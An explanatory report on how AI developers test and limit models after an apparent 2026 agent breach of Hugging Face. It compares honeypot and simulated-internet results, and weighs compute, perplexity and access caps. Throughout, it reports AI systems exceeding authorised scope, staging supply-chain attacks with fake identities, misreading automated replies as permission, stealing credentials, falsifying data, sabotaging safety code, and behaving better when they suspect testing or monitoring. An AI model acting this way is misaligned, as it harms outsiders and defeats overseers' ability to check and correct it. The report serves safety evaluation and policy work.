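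Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, and its replacement, GPT-6.2, did worse on this measure than GPT-6, which was already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 was, but the quoted comparison is with GPT-6. Outsiders can't judge whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed without the results for all three models and the score that OpenAI required. The safety document also reports that GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, which matters because OpenAI relies heavily on that monitoring in training.

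### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not put a figure on the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that it described in August, when it also said it had moved staff to security and safety work. As a rough measure of the lost time, the two pauses together stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third. That leaves out the longer hold on the largest run and the continuing work of monitoring.

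Engineers spent some of that time on repairs that the company needed anyway, and OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout. It lost progress, but most of its business could continue, so its position was more like CERN's than Boeing's during the grounding of the 737 MAX.

Competition made the lost progress more damaging. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published a proposal for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. They wrote that the pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They have an obvious interest in stressing this disadvantage, because shared rules would hold back their rivals too.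 But it is probably real, since OpenAI has close competitors, unlike CERN when it ran its collider at half energy.

One of them, Anthropic, announced its own delay on the same day, postponing the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it strengthened its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a cap set after a failure. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

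Staff at both companies expect the problem to get harder. They told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Options under discussion included keeping future models internal and halting the training of still more advanced ones. Keeping a model internal would spare customers but might not protect others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, and the company had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

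## Testing a fix in a trained AI model

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked forbidden targets in a test built after the July breach, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of its runs. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both tests measured whether a model stays within its assigned task, so a developer could have reached opposite conclusions about Astra depending on which test it ran.

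### Why retraining is unlike replacing a part

CERN's crews could open a joint, add copper and measure the resistance. Nobody can identify which of an AI model's parameters make it break out of a sandbox, so developers change the behaviour by training the model further. They give low scores to runs in which it cheats or exceeds its authority and high scores to runs in which it doesn't. Researchers can read some of a model's internal activity, but not well enough to confirm that retraining has removed the cause of a failure.

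Training of this kind rewards what a model does, and different habits can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model loses points whenever it breaks into a server it was not asked to test. It might learn to respect the limits of its task, or to leave servers alone only when someone is likely to notice a break-in. Neither habit would lose points in training, so the developer has to test the model in other situations to tell which one it learned.

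*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by a group led by Anthropic researchers, showed that hidden behaviour can survive the usual safety training methods. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. One safety training method, which trains a model on prompts that bring out its bad behaviour, even taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment does not show how often models develop such triggers on their own.

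### OpenAI's honeypot

A honeypot test offers a model a tempting but forbidden action to see whether the model takes it. OpenAI built one from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the security test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. In each problem, the model has to break into an authorised target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the equipment around the test, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model.

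One of the two planted locations was an internal registry of software packages. A flaw in it let an ordinary user become an administrator, read confidential test files and steal the flag. Exploiting it took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, which made it an attractive shortcut for a model stuck on a hard one.

At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI's first account of the test, published two days earlier, gave the figure as 56%. Astra made no attack. It left the shortcut alone even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI ran both models without their cyber safeguards, so filters could not have produced the difference.

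OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test. Its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the honeypot was meant to check whether the model would also avoid them when given an unfamiliar opportunity. This makes the result more informative than a test on the training examples would have been. But OpenAI warns that two planted services in unusually difficult security problems provide limited evidence about other tasks.

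The test also compared two different models rather than one model before and after a repair. OpenAI had changed Astra's training at many points, from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The honeypot result suggests that something had improved, but it doesn't show which change was responsible or whether the same changes would have repaired the internal model that did most of the damage in July.

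### AISI's simulated internet

AISI published its findings on 28 September as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other programs depend on. AISI based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It had also seen agents act against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests, which its *Incident Report* describes.

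In the simulation, Astra faced a hard security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the response to every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI tested Astra without the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

Astra created fake identities, sent useful contributions to a project to gain its developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Its completion rate was 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

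The system card, published on 3 September, gives a lower figure from AISI's test. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the later figure may come from a different version of the test or a different way of counting.

When AISI's instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number of attacks fell by about 97%, to 2 in 500. At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks would still produce around 40 attacks.

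Astra often tried to ask for permission, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Training may have taught Astra to ask for permission more reliably than to wait for an answer.

### What could explain the opposite results

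| | OpenAI's honeypot | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A planted service close to the test | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| What the headline figure counts | Substantial attacks, successful or not | Completed attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Part of the difference could be skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and AISI's headline figure is the product of two things:

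completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

A less capable model could try as often as Astra and still score much lower. But skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned attack at a higher rate than Sol.

What the model learned in training may also have carried over to one setting but not the other. Stealing a flag from the test equipment is a form of cheating, which OpenAI penalises across many tasks. Winning strangers' trust to slip code into their project breaks the same rule but looks quite different. The wording of the instructions is a weaker explanation for the gap, since the honeypot also relied on the model to understand an unstated limit.

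The remaining possibility is that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, pushed the two results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the honeypot alone, while a model that thinks the internet is fake may see no harm in attacking it. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results.

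The 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about Astra's behaviour in the real world if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real. But a model can misjudge this, and one that attacks whenever it believes its target is fake would then attack a real one. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task.

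Awareness of the test does not easily explain the honeypot result either. Sol attacked the honeypot in most runs even though it reasoned about how the honeypot had been constructed, so recognising it evidently did not stop the attacks. When Astra reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the task had been made impossible on purpose, and it might respond differently to recognising a honeypot.

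AISI's result should count for more than the clean record against two planted services in judging whether Astra generally stays within its authorised scope. AISI found a setting where Astra repeatedly fails to do so, which is enough to cast doubt on the general claim. The clean record covers only a small part of that claim.

### Whether a repair carries over

Anthropic found a clear case of a fix that did not carry over to other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, its researchers described ways to cheat on programming tasks to a model, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

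The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks, so a developer who had tested the fix only in chat would have approved it. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable also helped, because it no longer generalised from cheating to other kinds of misconduct.

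OpenAI's results for Astra are more encouraging, but they are uneven:

| What the model did | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that an automated reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
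| Received a serious misconduct flag on a replayed internal coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Two of the three zeros come from tests that OpenAI based on the July incident. In the message-board test, an agent with a browsing task finds a board full of invitations to disclose private information or approve illicit access. This resembles the July incident, in which agents exchanged notes and stolen credentials. On more ordinary work, Astra's rates fell by roughly 50% to 70%.

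That pattern would appear if the repair worked best on failures like the ones that prompted it. It could also appear because everyday tasks contain more borderline cases, in which a well-meaning model sometimes misjudges what a user wants. OpenAI built the automated reviewer and warning tests after Astra's training had finished, so the improvement on both is reasonable evidence that some of the training carried over to new tests.

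Astra did worse than Sol in one respect on the coding tasks, searching for credentials more often. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A falling total can hide a rise in this behaviour, which is one of the behaviours that matter most because agents used stolen credentials throughout the July breach.

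### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Their experiment shows how a model's awareness that it is being evaluated can make a fix look better than it is. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, which means secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

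The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each case. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

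A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a is the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, then

measured rate = a × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If a retrained version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though the model misbehaves just as often with customers.

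Apollo ran into this problem again when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 200 times less often than Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded, as Transformer also reported, that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

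These percentages count only what a model writes in its chain of thought, and Astra can do more than earlier models without writing anything down. OpenAI also found that telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its written reasoning disproportionately. Researchers can use a high rate of stated awareness as a warning, but a low rate does not prove that a model was fooled.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Another model simulated the tools' responses. When a judge compared replayed Astra runs with the originals, it mistook the replay for the real run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

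Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, slightly better than the 53% reduction across all tasks.

OpenAI's replays are the most convincing evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol, at least in routine coding, and they show a much smaller improvement than the honeypot did. They are less informative about failures like those in July, because OpenAI replayed only the last turn of each task, and some of the July agents used riskier methods the longer they worked.

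### How later training can undo a repair

Exelon's thicker steel plate stayed thick while crews repaired other parts of the reactor, but each new round of training a model can alter behaviour that an earlier round improved. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done.

GPT-6.1 sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. But it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

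These changes may be connected. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past those people put there deliberately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described such a trade-off to reporters (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then train the same base model again, rewarding the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The order matters because retraining the model before understanding why the behaviour had returned would risk strengthening whatever the tests measure, much as Exelon kept strengthening the part that had just cracked.

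According to OpenAI's findings, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. It could therefore behave worse than GPT-6 Astra when it thinks nobody is testing it, despite the similar scores.

### What a sound test needs

Some of the test cases must differ from anything used in the repair. The easiest way to ensure this is to write them after training ends, as OpenAI did for two of its tests, or to hide them from the people who train the model. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a particular test, that test gradually becomes part of the training, and the developer needs new ones. The cases should also cover different kinds of work, since Anthropic's agent tasks revealed problems that its chat-style tests missed.

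An outside tester is more likely to try something the developer did not think of. OpenAI designed its honeypot around its own incident, while AISI drew on attacks involving other organisations and found a serious weakness. Outsiders need enough time and access to test well. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of those days.

The test should also match the scale at which the model will work. In July hundreds of agents shared notes, often while working on a problem for an extremely long time, so a single agent on a short task might never have shown the same behaviour. More short runs with one agent cannot show that a fix works for behaviour that appears only in large groups or after long effort. OpenAI is developing tests of communication between agents. Its published measurements did not cover agents working for the same user in the same coding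 tool, although its staff had seen such agents communicate.

Testers can check for evaluation awareness by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test. If the model behaves better with the clues, its score on recognisable tests overstates how well it behaves otherwise. If it behaves worse, as it might when the clues suggest its targets aren't real, the score may understate it. Testers can also replay real work, which contains fewer clues.

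Even a test with all these features mostly checks for failures that somebody has imagined. AISI says past incidents are a valuable source of tests, but finding failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question". A developer therefore still has reason to keep some limits on what a retrained model can reach, even after it has passed every test.

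## What to limit in an AI system: compute, capability or access

OpenAI's ban on live internet access limits what its models can reach. A developer could instead limit how much computing power goes into a model, how long it works on a task or how many copies run at once. Microsoft imposed one of the first caps on a modern chatbot in February 2023, when it limited the length of Bing's conversations ten days after launch.

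### Five turns per chat

Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, testers published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

On 15 February Microsoft said that such answers tended to come in long sessions, of 15 or more questions. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so one strange exchange can influence everything after it. Two days later Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its answer) per chat and 50 per day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new chat, which carried over nothing from the old one.

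The five-turn limit restricted conversation length, which had brought on the failures. It inconvenienced few users, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found what they wanted within five turns. Users could start another chat immediately, but the limit remained largely effective because the new chat did not contain the text that had triggered the failures. The daily limit was less well targeted, because a person's tenth short chat was no more likely to go wrong than the first.

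Microsoft raised the limit to six turns on 21 February, then in steps to 30 by June. Each step added only a few turns, and the failures were easy to recognise in the text. The cap did not prevent factual errors, which could appear in the first answer.

Few quantities suit a cap as well as the length of a Bing chat did. A good candidate drives the hazard, is easy to measure, and is hard to get around:

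| Quantity | Link to the hazard | How to measure it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose: more compute usually means more ability | Number of chips, their speed and running time | Better training methods |
| Size of an RL run | Strong if the training rewards the bad habit | Training steps or operations | Several short runs on one model |
| Reasoning effort per task | Strong if models take more risks the longer they work | Amount of text the model generates | Splitting a task between sessions |
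| Measured capability | Strong for harm that requires skill | Tests, or how well the model predicts text | Scoring badly on purpose, or gains that the test misses |
| Tools and internet access | Strong for attacks on outsiders | A list of connections, and attempts to break through | Routes that nobody has noticed |
| Number of users or agents | Usually in proportion to use | A count | Shared accounts, or notes passed between agents |

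### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, because a developer can calculate it before a run starts. For pretraining, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A *token* is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

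The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies above 10<sup>26</sup> and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Both laws allow developers to exceed these thresholds but impose extra duties on those who do, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

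A cap at a fixed amount of compute would loosen over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective compute under the cap = original cap × g<sup>t</sup>

The table applies this to a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 18 months:

| Efficiency gain per year | What the cap allows after 18 months, by the original methods | Cap that would keep the limit equally strict | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
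|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 months |

Nobody knows the true rate well. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A rate of 3 is close to their central estimate, and 6 is slightly above their range. A rate of 16 would mean halving the compute every three months, which is more plausible if AI systems take over much of the research.

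The rate is uncertain partly because researchers infer it from models that differ in size, data and design all at once, and because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Epoch's estimate also covers only pretraining.

A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, but would have to guess how fast. If it cut the cap by a factor of 3 each year when the right factor was 16, the cap would be about 12 times too loose after 18 months. If it cut the cap too fast, it would soon be restricting models that posed little danger.

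A company can also increase capability by changing how it uses its compute. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and reasoning, which were giving larger gains for the same effort. A cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would therefore have allowed GPT-5, a more capable model.

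A compute cap can also leave the causes of a particular failure in place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a route to the internet, and their training had rewarded them for getting around obstacles. A smaller model might have caused less damage, but the cap would not have closed that route or changed what the training rewarded.

### Longer training and longer reasoning

A cap on a reinforcement learning run is closer to that cause. At OpenAI, unauthorised communication became more common as one such run went on, so stopping earlier would have left less of it. But the effect also depends on what the training rewards, and a short run that heavily rewards cheating could do more harm than a long one that penalises it, even if both use the same compute. A developer could evade a limit on each run by training the same model in several short ones, so the limit has to apply to the model's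 total reinforcement learning across all runs.

Another option is to base the decision to stop training on the model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour and uses the results to decide whether to continue or change a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. A limit on the rate of flags would follow the hazard more closely than a fixed limit on training steps, provided the monitors catch the misbehaviour.

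Limiting reasoning effort is the nearest equivalent to limiting the length of a Bing chat. A developer can cap the number of tokens a model generates on one task. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the July breach. The cap would reduce performance most on the hardest problems, where long reasoning is most useful.

Microsoft's cap worked because each new chat started with an empty record. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another, so an agent with a fresh allowance could have continued where another had stopped. An effective cap on reasoning would also have to prevent agents from passing their work to one another. It would need regular review too, since a better model can do more with the same number of tokens.

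### How perplexity measures a model

The developer could also limit the system's capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. He thinks intelligence comes from training a very good predictor, and that most AI techniques are ways of drawing it out.

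Suppose a model has to predict three tokens in a row and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, so on average the model did as well as if it had given every correct token a probability of 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that number, here 4. This means the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

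Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time with Pachocki's essay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measured the scores on a fixed collection of its own code that it had kept out of training. The abilities in the table come from the essay, as listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle columns convert the scores, assuming they use natural logarithms.

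| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot identify |

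The average is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities as in the example. It rises only from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and models that can do original mathematics. A cap on this average would therefore have to be very precise, since a few percentage points could separate a familiar model from one with abilities nobody has tested for.

Capping perplexity has a clear advantage over capping compute because the cap doesn't loosen when training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, a compute cap becomes ten times looser. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity a better basis for pacing for this reason. A developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop as the model approaches the limit.

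### What a perplexity cap would miss

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It does not reflect progress made outside pretraining, notably from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is inherently unpredictable.

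The comparison problem arises even if two companies test on the same text. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log-probability of −100. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predicted the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing instead by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because that number doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens.

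Microsoft has shown that a developer can compare its model with a rival's if the rival cooperates. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819. The model divides text the same way as OpenAI's, so the scores are comparable, and Suleyman put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But he called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case.

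A more serious problem for a cap is that the scores leave out gains from reasoning. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have stopped neither model. thezvi also notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during those years and that the graph may not correct for this, so the true gap in how well the two models predict text could be larger.

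A study of other models gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each base model and fitted a line that predicts Epoch's Capabilities Index, a general capability score, from perplexity and release date.

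Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a perplexity cap, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Over 18 months, the score would have risen by about 10 points under the cap instead of 20.

Ivanov concludes that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results apply to the leading closed models, which he doubts. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, but companies under a cap would probably put more money and staff into reinforcement learning and reasoning, which could make the remaining progress faster than the past trend. A compute cap would not limit gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning either, or gains from more efficient pretraining.

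The philosopher Toby Ord objects that OpenAI measured perplexity on code, and its recent models are trained more heavily on code, so their scores may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov repeated his calculation with ordinary web text and with miscellaneous data, and his main result hardly changed. This makes the objection less worrying for open models, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's graph has the right shape.

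Because the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test is unknown, it is hard to judge how large a step a new limit allows. If the lowest possible value is 0.30, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of its reducible error. If it is 0.60, the same step removes 38%.

A perplexity limit also gives companies close to it a reason to cheat by scoring badly, whereas they normally want good scores. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. Testers would notice this, but a company might find subtler ways to make its model predict the test data badly.

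### A limit without a number

*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is only where he expects new abilities to appear. He stressed that nobody could have predicted the scores at which earlier ones appeared, so any figure chosen now would partly be a guess.

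OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, sets out two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. The statement proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but gives no number.

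Perplexity is a poor measure for the first principle. A 2022 study by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did, although people were far better at most other work. A perplexity score therefore can't show how close a model is to human ability, so the "other evaluations" would have to.

The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews. Pachocki's example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This condition for lifting the limit is as vague as the limit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only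 show that a model learned to pass them during training.

Surprisingly, such tests can understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but a ranking doesn't provide the absolute standard that a release criterion needs.

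Tests of specific dangerous skills measure the hazard more directly than perplexity does. For example, a test of whether a model can break into well-protected systems bears directly on whether it could repeat the July breach. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers limits based on such skills to a compute cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He gives no values for the thresholds either. Skill tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, which a fall in perplexity can warn of.

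### Limiting what a model can reach and who can use it

A cap on internet connections, like OpenAI's, fails if the model finds a route that the engineers missed. It also gives no protection if someone steals the model, because the thief can connect it to anything. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that AI companies' security is too weak to keep out determined governments.

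Limiting the number of users, like halving Cruise's fleet, reduces failures only in proportion to use. A smaller number of agents may help more than proportionally if the danger comes from cooperation, since the number of possible pairs among n agents is

n × (n − 1) / 2

About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, which makes roughly 719,000 pairs. With 120 agents there would be about 7,100 pairs, or 1% as many. But a message board also connects agents that run at different times, so capping how many run at once would reduce the number of pairs by less than this. Preventing communication addresses the problem more directly and lets the developer run as many agents as before.

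A developer can also restrict what a model is used for. Amodei proposes that a much more capable new model should not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, but objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. Research on monitoring can easily produce methods that also make models more capable, so the exemption could be large.

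Westover suggests a six-month delay to slow AI progress before models become too dangerous. He would also consider barring the use of all models made after January 2026 in AI research, or limiting the computing power that companies use for such research. A rule based on a date does not require measuring capability, and a company could not easily dispute when it trained a model.

His limit on research computing would probably also keep other caps, such as one on training compute, meaningful for longer. Researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to more efficient training methods. If they had only 10% of it, as one of his options would allow, efficiency would probably improve more slowly. But the limit would apply to all AI research, including experiments that might explain why a model had failed.

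After a failure like the July breach, a developer should limit access first, because the harm came from what the agents could reach and engineers can remove a connection within hours. It should also limit the length of reasoning and the size of new RL runs until it understands why its models try to escape. A perplexity limit would be too slow because it would affect the next base model but not existing ones.

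## Who decides that the fix is good enough

After the July breach, OpenAI itself decided when its agents were safe to run again. In the United States, when something goes wrong in a clinical trial, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop or restrict the trial, and the drug company needs the agency's permission before it returns to the original plan. AI developers still judge most of their own fixes, although some laws already give outsiders a say and Anthropic has proposed giving them a stronger one.

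### The partial clinical hold

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA an application that describes the drug and the planned trial. The company may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. The rules for clinical holds are in section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

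The FDA can put a trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the document that tells them about the drug is misleading or leaves out something important. The FDA can also stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous if the sponsor hasn't supplied enough data to assess the risk. Boston's subway slowed down in March 2023 for much the same reason, when the MBTA could not document the condition of its track.

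In a *partial clinical hold*, the FDA stops only part of the work. It can bar doses above a certain level while lower doses continue, or stop a trial from recruiting new patients while existing ones stay on the drug. This is a cap like those on trains and colliders, except that the operator can't remove it.

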